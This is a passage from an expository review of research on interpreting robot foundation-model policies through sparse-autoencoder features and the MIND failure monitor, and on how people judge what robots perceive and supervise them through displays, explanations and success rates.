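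In the OpenVLA layer that Ahmed and colleagues studied, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The dictionary has 16,384 features, but only 40 to 50 are on at once, which is few enough to read as a list. The list is incomplete, since on one set of tasks it left about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

A better reconstruction might not solve this. Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then ran the policy. In one OpenVLA layer, the reconstruction captured 99.8 per cent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68 to 0.2 per cent, so the policy depended on the small part that the features missed. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build up. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time under the same test.

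The advantage of features over probes is that they can reveal quantities nobody thought to look for. They aren't always better at finding a known fact. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations of other networks in which features didn't consistently beat simple linear methods.

### Testing a name by forcing the feature on

To name a feature, researchers usually start by looking at the moments when it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in π0.5 that was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. The feature might help the policy line up the grasp, or it might just be active at the same time.

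To find out, they artificially strengthened the feature while the robot worked. In three simulated tasks, the arm moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. When they strengthened another feature, normally active while the robot carried something to its destination, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight there. Both results match the features' names. Häon and colleagues instead named groups of neurons after the words most closely associated with them. Artificially activating the "fast" groups in OpenVLA produced 28 per cent more arm movement on average than activating the "slow" ones.

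This kind of test can also show what the robot is looking for. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) altered two or three features at the noun in the instruction, such as "apple", without changing the words or the camera image. The robot then went for the other object in all 60 trials, which is good evidence that those features specify the target.

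When changing a feature has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Swann and colleagues report that many features with a clear pattern had little or no predictable effect. Grant and colleagues switched off features one at a time and saw no change in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the policy. They suggest that policies store the same concept in several features, so the others make up for the missing one. If so, a feature's name can be right even when switching the feature off seems to change nothing.

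### A monitor with named features

Ahmed and colleagues combine all these tools in MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), which is meant to detect when a robot is failing and explain why, based on what its policy represented.

They first list concepts, some about the current state ("bowl grasped") and some about what the policy is about to do ("gripper closing next"), and then use a rule to name features after them. Precision is the share of a feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active. A feature qualifies for a name if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it has activated at least 50 times. For example, if a feature activates 100 times and the gripper closes next in 94 of those cases, out of 940 such closures in total, its precision is 0.94 and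 its recall is 0.10, so it qualifies as "gripper closing next". If a feature qualifies for several names, it gets the one with the highest recall.

The name must then meet the same thresholds on runs that were not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these included eight new starting arrangements and a task that had not been used at any stage of the method. On the new starting arrangements, 15 to 31 features kept the name of an upcoming action and 13 to 28 kept the name of a state, depending on the set of tasks. Individual neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of OpenVLA yielded no names, which is a convincing control because a lax rule would have found names in noise.

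The main example for MIND is a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too soon. If it had misjudged the position, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" should have been on even though the gripper wasn't near the bowl. If that feature is off while "gripper closing next" is on, MIND reports an early decision to close. A developer would then work on the timing of the grasp rather than the vision.

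The diagnosis depends on treating an inactive feature as a sign that the policy didn't represent something. That is risky because the minimum recall is only 0.05, so a feature can be named "gripper near the bowl" while missing 95 per cent of the moments when the gripper is there. In the real robot's main network, probes found every concept on the list for the stove task, but the dictionary had named features for only 14 of them, so a policy can evidently represent something for which MIND has no working feature.

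#### Do the names predict behaviour?

Ahmed and colleagues artificially activated OpenVLA's features for 14 kinds of motion, such as moving up or to one side. For 12 of them, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Activating other features or random directions equally strongly never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. The two weaker results were both for moving down. The 14 motions did not include closing the gripper, and the method doesn't use this test for names of states, so neither feature in the bowl example has passed it on OpenVLA.

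With π0.5, the results were reversed. Forcing on the feature named for movement in the $+x$ direction cut the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent. Another feature raised it to 100 per cent, but that one was labelled $-x$ and wasn't precise enough to be named. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still right, because probes fitted with labels show the same reversal, so it must come from how π0.5 encodes its actions. They may well be right, but by the usual standard, which they describe, a name is confirmed when the behaviour changes as the name predicts, and here it did the opposite. The feature clearly affects movement along that axis and is a good predictor of which way the arm will go, but it doesn't cause the arm to go that way.

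#### Detecting failures

While the robot works, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how much of the time it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched. A formula turns these figures, $z_j$, into a failure score $s$. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. In its linear version, the score splits exactly into contributions:

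$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

The bars mark averages over successful runs. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 4 and has been on for 60 per cent of recent frames instead of the usual 10 per cent, it adds 2.0 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −5 and has been on for none of those frames instead of the usual 30 per cent, it adds 1.5. MIND would list these two as the main reasons for the alarm.

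In one recorded failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the evidence. Another 32 per cent came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which shows only that something was unusual.

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that used the full activations, without names. Each cell gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

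| Policy and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
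| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The two monitors are about equally good. For simulated π0.5, halving the false alarms means a difference of only two or three of the 88 successful runs. More importantly, restricting the monitor to named features barely reduced its performance. However, the simulated π0.5 result comes from a tree-based score, and the exact split into contributions applies only to the linear one.

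On the real robot, the scores for both monitors are so uncertain that they could be due to chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so there was little failure to detect. The best of several versions of MIND caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, with one false alarm in 8 successful runs. This result probably looks better than it should, because it comes from choosing the best of several versions on so few runs. Ahmed and colleagues haven't yet forced features on in the real robot.

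### General concepts or memorised episodes?

Swann and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion a few months earlier. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event across many different episodes, and memorised if it was tied to a particular episode or scene. By their count, 99.6 per cent of the features in OpenVLA were memorised. For π0.5, the figure was 97 per cent after training on LIBERO, a small set of simulated tasks, and 89 per cent after training on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real recordings. If nearly all of a policy's features are memorised, they are little help in predicting how it will represent a new kitchen.

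Ahmed and colleagues blame the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged the activations of all the tokens in a frame before fitting their autoencoders. Most tokens are image patches, so averaging could easily hide a feature that appears at only one word or one part of the coming movement. Swann and colleagues also sorted the features automatically, using a formula fitted to 30 hand-labelled examples for each set of training data.

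Swann and colleagues concede that the formula misses some general features. One that marked the arm's starting position was active in 73 per cent of episodes, but the formula classed it as memorised because it came on only once in each. Another responded to grasping lids of every sort, but lids were too rare in the data for it to qualify as general. The researchers rely more on the comparison between training sets, in which more varied data gave more general features. That comparison looks sound, since any bias in the formula probably affected both sets.

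The two groups report similar numbers for OpenVLA but draw different conclusions. Even in the best case, MIND's names held for 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4 per cent, about the same as the 0.45 per cent that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The groups disagree mostly about the remaining features. Swann and colleagues count them as memorised, whereas Ahmed and colleagues treat them as merely unnamed, perhaps because they correspond to something that isn't on the list of concepts.

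MIND's monitor used far more named features for π0.5 (4,425), but "general" means less there, because each name had to hold only when the objects were in new positions, not when the task was new. Swann and colleagues note that all ten tasks share one scene in two of the LIBERO task sets, so even OpenVLA's new task may have looked familiar.

A comparison of architectures by Grant and colleagues partly supports the complaint about averaging. They ran policies on reconstructed activations, as Jin and colleagues did, and averaging over tokens cut π0.5's success from 81 to 3 per cent. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, did equally well with or without averaging. So averaging can destroy information that the robot needs, but this depends on the architecture, and Grant and colleagues didn't count how many features were general. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the words separate and averaging only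 within each image. They found fewer than ten general features per layer, though they suspect they had too little data.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues raises a different worry about names. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while it faced another scene. π0.5 retraced its old path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. If the activations stood for "pick up the cup", the arm should have reached for a cup in the new scene. In tests with a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5.

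A feature named "gripper near the bowl" might therefore mean "gripper near the place where the bowl usually stands". But Grant and colleagues inserted the activations into the last two layers of π0.5's action expert, where one would expect coordinates rather than concepts. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the moved object. The feature names that Ahmed and colleagues found in π0.5 also still held when they moved objects by up to 13 centimetres in simulation.

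*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* questions both sides' assumption that each feature is a single direction. A gripper's opening varies continuously, and an ordinary autoencoder may split it into several features for different stages. Letting a feature span a few dimensions can keep the opening as one feature, and this made the tests with the altered noun more reliable. Ordinary autoencoders did better on other measures. If the number of features depends this much on the choice of autoencoder, the percentage that are "memorised" reflects the autoencoder as well as the policy.

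### Who can use these readings

For now, these tools are for developers. They require access to the network's internals, recorded attempts at the task and, for naming the features, labels showing when each concept was true. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues used only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 at the cup task, but each task needed its own version of π0.5 and its own dictionary. A household user has none of this and would have little use for a list of active features.

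MIND therefore passes its record to a language model, which writes a short note. The model receives the instruction, the times when each named feature was on and the main reasons for the alarm, but no images. Its prompt forbids introducing other concepts. The note comes from a separate model that had no part in choosing the movement, unlike the text that some policies write before they act. For the failure in which the gripper closed early, the language model wrote that the policy "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting sign that the gripper was closed.

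The model's answers mostly match the record. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of those about grasping, holding, placing and movement did. But the note gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed runs, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the real stove task, the model correctly diagnosed 3 of 8 failures and the rule 4. The model makes the record easier to read but doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate, and people may trust a diagnosis more in a fluent sentence than in a table.

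Many of the mistakes on the stove came from features for "holding the lid" that activated briefly when the robot had never grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the record, but the policy may have wrongly represented the lid as held, which an operator would want to know. Forcing the feature on could help distinguish these explanations. If the arm then carried on to the pot with an empty hand, the feature would probably be part of how the policy represents holding the lid.

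Nobody seems to have tested such readings with operators. Ahmed and colleagues checked their notes against the simulator and the record, and neither they nor Swann and colleagues report a test with people supervising a robot. An alarm alone may be as useful to an operator as an alarm with a note that is wrong two times out of three. Developers can tolerate more mistakes, because they can replay the recording and check whether the gripper closed before it reached the bowl.

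## What people assume a robot perceives, and what corrects them

Household users can't inspect a robot's neural network, and many robots have no screen. People predict what such a robot will do from what they already assume about its senses. Someone who steps behind a reversing robot may not get out of the way if they believe it has detected them and will stop.

To predict what a robot will do, a person has to know what the robot knows about the scene they share. Thellman and Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. The robot's knowledge depends on sensors that may work nothing like human senses. A robot with radar can detect someone behind a curtain, while one that looks the same but has an ordinary camera may miss a glass door in plain view.

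The four views differ on how to deal with this. A robot designed to behave as people expect will keep running into expectations that its sensors can't meet. Displays and explanations are meant to correct those expectations, but people may not need them for long if a little experience with the robot has the same effect.

Wang and colleagues, who tested the markers for Pepper's field of view, describe an earlier study in which participants wrongly assumed that a robot could see an object they wanted. The robot was tidying the middle of a table while a person at the right-hand end watched a video. The person asked it to pass a cup they had left at the other end. The cup was outside the robot's narrow camera view, and the robot had been too busy to look round, so its representation of the table didn't include the cup. Participants expected the robot to hand the cup over and wanted an explanation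 that they wouldn't have needed if they had known how little it could see.

People may not realise that they are guessing. In the later experiment with markers, participants were less accurate without one, but not significantly less confident. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023), a systematic review, warns of more dangerous assumptions, for example that a robot will spot hazards for the person working beside it or notice its own mistakes.

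### A ball, two containers and a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke adapted a test that psychologists give to children to measure these assumptions. In the original, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the ball to a box. A child who understands that people can have false beliefs will expect Sally to look in the basket.

In a video version of the Sally-Anne test, the robot Pepper took Sally's place. An experimenter put a ball in the left of two containers, drew a curtain in front of Pepper, silently moved the ball to the right container and asked where it was. Pepper answered by pointing with one arm. Viewers who glanced at the left arm before either arm moved presumably thought Pepper had missed the switch. In a practice trial, 20 of the 22 people who glanced at an arm before either moved looked at the correct one, so they expected the robot to see the ball and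 answer sensibly.

In the first experiment, 30 people saw a blackout curtain. Of the 13 who glanced in time, 11 looked at the left arm (p = 0.022), so most assumed that Pepper, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. Another 30 people saw a clear shower curtain. Six of their ten usable glances went to the right arm and four to the left, which is close to chance. People seem to have been unsure whether a robot can see through clear plastic, although ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate tendency either way.

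The second experiment, with 30 more people, used the blackout curtain and containers that made distinctive noises. A person behind the curtain who had learned the noises would know that the ball had moved. To work this out, the listener has to hear each noise, connect it with a container and realise that it matters. All eight usable glances went to the same arm, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people thought Pepper could do this.

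However, their paper contradicts itself about which arm people glanced at. The results give the left arm, which by the logic of the experiment would mean that people thought Pepper had *not* worked out where the ball was, but the conclusion holds only if it was the right arm. "Left" is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper builds on the conclusion, but eight glances to the left would also agree with the 11 out of 13 in the first experiment. The result is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

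### Learning by watching

In the third experiment, Thellman and Ziemke gave the robot senses that people wouldn't expect. It always pointed to the ball when they used the blackout curtain, but to the ball's old place when they used the shower curtain, as though clear plastic blocked its view. The ball changed sides each time, so nobody could do well by always looking at the same arm.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
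|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of correct predictions | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Usable glances | 23 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 26 |

The upward trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and most of the improvement came after people had watched the robot once.

The first figure understates how well people can predict what a robot sees. It matches the score that the 23 glances from the first experiment would get if the robot could see through a blackout curtain but not a shower curtain. Two people had expected the robot to know about the switch behind the blackout curtain, and four had expected the shower curtain to block its view, which makes 6 out of 23. If Pepper had seen as a person does, the same glances would have scored 17 out of 23, or 0.74. People's initial assumptions therefore suited a robot with human-like sight, and within a few trials they could predict a robot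 with unusual sight about equally well.

It is less clear what they had learned. Someone could predict every answer with the rule "this robot is always right" or "this robot is always wrong" without knowing how well it sees. A trial with a cardboard box instead of a curtain might have shown whether they were relying on such a rule or understood what the robot could see.

The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Perlmutter and colleagues, in which people saw a robot's perception on a screen for ten commands and lost the benefit as soon as the screen went off. But that robot misheard words and misjudged pointing in many different ways, whereas Pepper had one peculiarity that never changed. People may well learn about a fixed limitation, such as a narrow camera view, from experience, but they would probably learn much less about a robot that mislabels a green mug only when a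 yellow lamp is on.

### Telling people in advance

The fourth experiment tested whether written descriptions could replace experience. Each of 65 new participants saw the blackout curtain, the shower curtain and the noisy containers once. Before each trial, 32 of them read a sentence or two about the robot's senses, for example that it "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". The other 33 read no description.

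People who were told about the robot's senses before meeting it made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63 per cent), and those who were not told made 16 out of 36 (44 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Thellman and Ziemke infer that giving people this information beforehand may have limited value, possibly because their assumptions are too strong to change.

The experiment was too small to show that words don't help. With so few glances, the true benefit could be anything from slightly below zero to about 40 percentage points. In the blackout trial, where the information contradicted a clear assumption, it raised the share of correct predictions by 42 points (p = 0.020), though this was only one trial of three and may have been luck. The 63 per cent is also close to what people in the third experiment managed after watching the robot once. If a sentence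 helps about as much as one observation, it could be very useful where the first mistake would be serious.

### Few glances and a robot that couldn't see

Thellman and Ziemke had planned for about 30 usable glances per trial. On average, only 38 per cent of participants looked at either arm in time, so each group supplied 8 to 16 usable glances per trial. Those who didn't look in time may have been the least sure what the robot would do. If so, the experiments left out the people who had the most trouble with the problem.

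Pepper also had no working vision in the videos. This hardly matters for finding out what people assume about a robot they have never met, but it matters more for the third experiment, because the researchers could make their robot err in the same way every time. A real detector might miss a mug because of glare and find it a moment later, so someone who observed such a robot once could draw the wrong conclusion.

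Thellman and Ziemke expect their findings to hold for other robots and for face-to-face meetings. They argue that people reason about beliefs in much the same way whether they are watching a puppet, a video or a real person. The argument is reasonable for beliefs, but it doesn't show that people would make the same assumptions about the senses of a robot without a face.

They also mention "white-cane" solutions, presumably visible signs of what a robot can't perceive. The deeper eye sockets that Wang and colleagues tested are a good example. A manufacturer could build them into the robot, so nobody would need augmented-reality glasses.

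A robot could also work out what the person wrongly believes. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that fetches items while estimating where its user thinks they are and in what order the user wants them. In a study with 110 participants, taking these beliefs and desires into account made the robot more transparent and reduced misunderstandings. However, it tracked only beliefs about the surroundings. To correct a user's beliefs about its senses, a robot would also need an accurate account of its own blind spots.

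### Looks, origin and manner

People usually can't tell what a robot senses or knows, so they rely on whatever clues they have, even though these can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, reported in *Human mental models of humanoid robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005), Hong Kong students watched a video of a robot talking to an experimenter. Half heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half heard it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. All of them then looked at photographs of 14 landmarks and estimated how likely the robot was to recognise each one.

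| Landmarks familiar to people in | First experiment: New York robot | First experiment: Hong Kong robot | Second experiment: New York robot | Second experiment: Hong Kong robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Hong Kong only | 64% | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| New York only | 58% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| Neither city | 34% | 48% | 49% | 56% |

A robot recognises whatever landmarks its developers have put in its data, wherever they built it. The students reasoned as if it had grown up where it was built. They expected it to know what people know, and they expected the New York robot to be worse than the Hong Kong robot at recognising Hong Kong's local landmarks. But they didn't expect the New York robot to be any better at recognising New York's.

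Lee and colleagues changed the robot's language and its origin together, so either could have caused the difference. The statistics for the first experiment also appear to cover only 30 of its 60 students, though the second experiment, with 48 students, showed much the same pattern. People's guesses about what a robot knows could affect how they instruct it. In earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite, students spent less time describing a landmark to someone they thought already knew it. A user who overestimates a robot's knowledge might give it too little detail.

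Appearance seems to matter less than one might expect. For *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people in the UK each saw a picture of one of three robots and wrote how they would expect it to explain ten household actions. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has one arm and a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 on a database's scale of human likeness. The small humanoid Nao scores 46 and the lifelike Nadine 97. The share of explanations that implied a mind was 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine.

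Even for the least human-like robot, nearly two-thirds of the explanations referred to thinking, wanting or perceiving, as in "The robot wants to look after the user's health". People did mention scanning and sensors more often with the Toyota robot. That might make them readier to believe that its senses differ from theirs, although nobody asked them to predict what it could detect. The correlation between human likeness and this kind of explanation was weak (0.18), and the study was exploratory. The instructions also described every robot as autonomous, which may have encouraged people to attribute minds to them all.

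A robot's behavior may affect how people interpret its mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had 50 men talk with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of the men, Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact, while for the rest it used the same words but stayed still. In one task, the men chose the most useful item to have on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. Two sessions went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, went off topic and gave illogical reasons.

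These errors sharply reduced trust in both versions of the robot and more than halved its influence on the men's choices, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Published accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. Drexel's account is more cautious, and reports that the loss of trust affected people's decisions only with the expressive robot. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), an article by four of the researchers, emphasises a difference in brain activity: regions that people use to reason about other minds became more active when the expressive robot erred.

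The link from brain activity through trust to decisions comes from exploratory analyses. In the main experiment the errors always came last, when the men may also have been tired of the robot, although further analyses with a different order gave slight support for the same pattern. The errors were also breaches of manners rather than failures of perception. If people also saw a missed mug as carelessness rather than a technical fault, they might be less inclined to look for the yellow lamp, but this is a guess that would need to be tested with a robot that misperceives things.

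### A track record instead of an inside view

Perhaps users don't need to know what a robot perceives. Someone who knows that a robot fetches the right mug nine times out of ten can decide whether to rely on it without knowing anything about its camera. The success rate also reflects every failure, including those that a display or an explanation would never reveal. Judging by success rate is attractive for robots that run on neural networks, because they may have no readable list of objects and researchers routinely publish the robots' success rates.

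In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how people without training in robotics use such records. They took 16 tasks, such as moving a banana from a stove to a sink, from published evaluations of three robot policies. The average success rate was about 66 per cent. They then offered four kinds of information, shown here for a request to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

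| Information | Example | People who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may try to pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | It has succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | It grasped a can, then stopped before putting it in the refrigerator | 71% |

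Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or kept failing attention checks. Each participant saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, from none to all of them, each paired with a different task. For each task, they saw a still picture of the robot, rated their confidence in it, and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The software chose the video at random, with the chance of a success matching the robot's real success rate.

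Every kind of information made people feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate made their predictions more accurate. People given that rate were right 61.9 per cent of the time, whereas always predicting success would have been right about 66 per cent of the time.

Sheidlower and colleagues inferred people's predictions from whether they agreed that they were confident in the robot, instead of asking for predictions directly. Agreement counted as predicting success, and any other answer, including "neutral", counted as predicting failure. A cautious person who thought success fairly likely might well have chosen "neutral", and one participant wrote that estimates below 70 per cent felt "iffy". The 61.9 per cent therefore probably understates how well people understood the estimates.

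In another respect the test was generous, because the "estimates" were the robots' real results on the same task, relabelled as predictions. A robot has no such results for a task it has never tried, and estimating them is still a research problem. Even with these ideal estimates, people may have been overconfident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent.

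Descriptions of failures didn't improve predictions, but they might help in a way the study didn't measure. A user who knows that a robot tends to drop vases still can't reliably predict whether it will drop a particular one, but can stand close enough to catch it.

Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 people in a university building to watch a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Most again found all four kinds of information useful, and seeing a real robot made some of them think about consequences, such as damage to a tiled floor. These participants made no predictions. Neither study included a group that could see what the robot had detected, so the studies can't show whether a record helps users more than access to the robot's representation.

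### What a record leaves out

Suppose a home robot has fetched the green mug in 90 of 100 attempts, succeeding in 88 of 90 by daylight and 2 of 10 under the yellow lamp. A user who asks for the mug this evening, with the lamp on, would be wrong to expect a 90 per cent chance of success. That overall rate is accurate, but most of the attempts were made in daylight. If the user could see the words "blue mug" on a screen, they would know at once that this attempt was going wrong.

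Records are also often short, so a success rate calculated from them can sound far more precise than it is. If a robot has succeeded in four attempts out of five, its observed success rate is 80 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent.

For a new task, the user has to rely on the record of a similar one, and similarity is hard to judge. Sheidlower and colleagues tried measuring it with software that compares task descriptions and with language models, but got more consistent results when three members of their laboratory watched the videos and discussed their disagreements. They matched tasks by the skills the robot needed, but tasks that require identical movements can still place quite different demands on the robot's perception. Fetching a green mug and fetching a white one are almost the same task by that standard, yet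 the yellow lamp might cause only the first to fail.

Some participants seem to have recognised this. Nineteen wrote that the value of a record depended on how similar the tasks were. When Sheidlower and colleagues asked what else would help, participants often wanted to know about the robot's capabilities, including whether it could identify colours and detect motion, and how it performed in different surroundings. A manufacturer could publish separate success rates for daylight and lamplight, but someone would first have to suspect that lighting mattered, which is much easier after seeing how the robot interpreted the scene.

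## Whether more information makes people better supervisors

A user can catch a wrong entry on a robot's screen, such as "blue mug", but only if they look at the screen, understand the entry and act in time. Supporters of displays and spoken explanations expect people who know more about a robot's picture of its situation to supervise it better, but the extra information might only make them feel better informed. To find out which, experimenters have to test what people do, such as whether they reject bad advice or take the wheel from a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian.

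Most of the evidence favours giving people more information. A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments in fields where mistakes can be dangerous found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance when people could observe a system's inner workings. The benefit came without extra mental workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised a system that did the work, but the reviewers didn't extend that conclusion to people who only monitored a system. Results also varied with the task, the system and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

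In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With fuller displays, the navigators had better situation awareness and no more mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder with every display, but fuller displays removed the effect of complexity on how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning.

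Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. The delay is often acceptable because two ships may take many minutes to close on each other, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where decisions are urgent. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, so the results don't show whether they would have overruled a bad manoeuvre.

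### Advice that is wrong a third of the time

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether people overrule bad advice. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, one of them a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic, a software assistant called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Messages from a commander confirmed whether the hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader's suggestions were right 66 per cent of the time. Participants had good reason to hurry, because they also had to watch the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answer questions.

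The researchers were looking for complacency, which here means accepting RoboLeader's advice without checking it. They counted how many wrong suggestions people accepted and treated very quick decisions as another sign. One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. A second group also learned the reason, and a third learned the reason and when RoboLeader had obtained the information behind it.

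If RoboLeader suggests a detour because of fog, but the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the operator should stay on the road. An operator who sees the reason "dense fog" can compare it with the commander's message and reject the suggestion, while one who sees no reason has to guess which hazard prompted it. Showing the time of the fog report could also help an operator who compares it with the time of the commander's message, but it could leave them wondering which of the two is out of date.

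In the first experiment, with 60 participants, giving the reason made people less complacent. Adding the time made them more complacent again, and they chose worse routes and their trust matched RoboLeader's actual reliability less closely. Wright and colleagues had predicted that more information would do harm by overloading people, but they concluded that the extra information was ambiguous. That seems the better explanation, since a time isn't much to read.

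This result raises doubts about the SAT model's recommendation to show how old the robot's information is. But the model's own example marks old reports with a colour, whereas a time alone leaves the operator to decide how much weight to give them.

Participants in the first experiment knew nothing about the suggested detour. Earlier research on RoboLeader had left open whether people accept bad advice because they trust the assistant too much or because they realise they don't know enough to overrule it. The map in the second experiment therefore showed hazards on both routes, and access to the assistant's reasons had little effect on complacency. Showing the time still seemed to make people more complacent, and they decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals influenced the results more than access to the reasons did.

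Wright and colleagues suggest that telling people more about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. The two experiments used different participants, so comparing them requires some care. But it makes sense that someone who can see the hazards on both roads depends less on an explanation of why RoboLeader recommends one of them. RoboLeader made proposals for people to accept or reject, which is one of the two kinds of task where the review found the clearest benefits. Even in this kind of task, adding a line of text could undo some of the benefit of the previous line.

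### A car that doesn't announce its failures

Drivers of partly automated cars have much less time than navigators. The car steers and brakes, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard or plans a path into it without raising an alarm, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

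They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator and gave each of them six such failures. In one, a pedestrian crossed against a red light. In another, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Each of four groups of 12 drivers had a different display. The first group saw only the road. The second also saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected. The third saw a green line along the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, and the fourth saw both the boxes and the line. When the car failed, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran straight into it. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night.

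Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary. That count is missing some events, since six for each of 48 drivers would make 288. When the analysis controlled for drivers' self-reported awareness, the choice of display made no significant difference to whether they took over (p = 0.2).

Wang and colleagues then split each display's estimated effect on takeovers, compared with no display, into the part that occurred through changes in awareness ratings and the rest. The first three columns below use the statistical model's scale, where positive numbers mean more successful takeovers. The trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

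| Display | Effect through rated awareness | Remaining effect | Sum | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 | Not significant |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.01 | +15.5 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | +20.8 |

Only the effects through rated awareness were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues infer that the displays make drivers more aware, which helps them take over. This may be right, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who had just failed to stop for a pedestrian would probably rate their awareness low, whatever they had noticed beforehand. In that case, the outcome would explain the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Freezing the simulator before the outcome and asking drivers what the car had detected would have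 avoided the problem.

The planned path is the most worrying case, because it raised trust considerably but its estimated effects on takeovers cancel out. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since the car drove properly between failures. But drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, so their higher trust is hardly evidence of better supervision.

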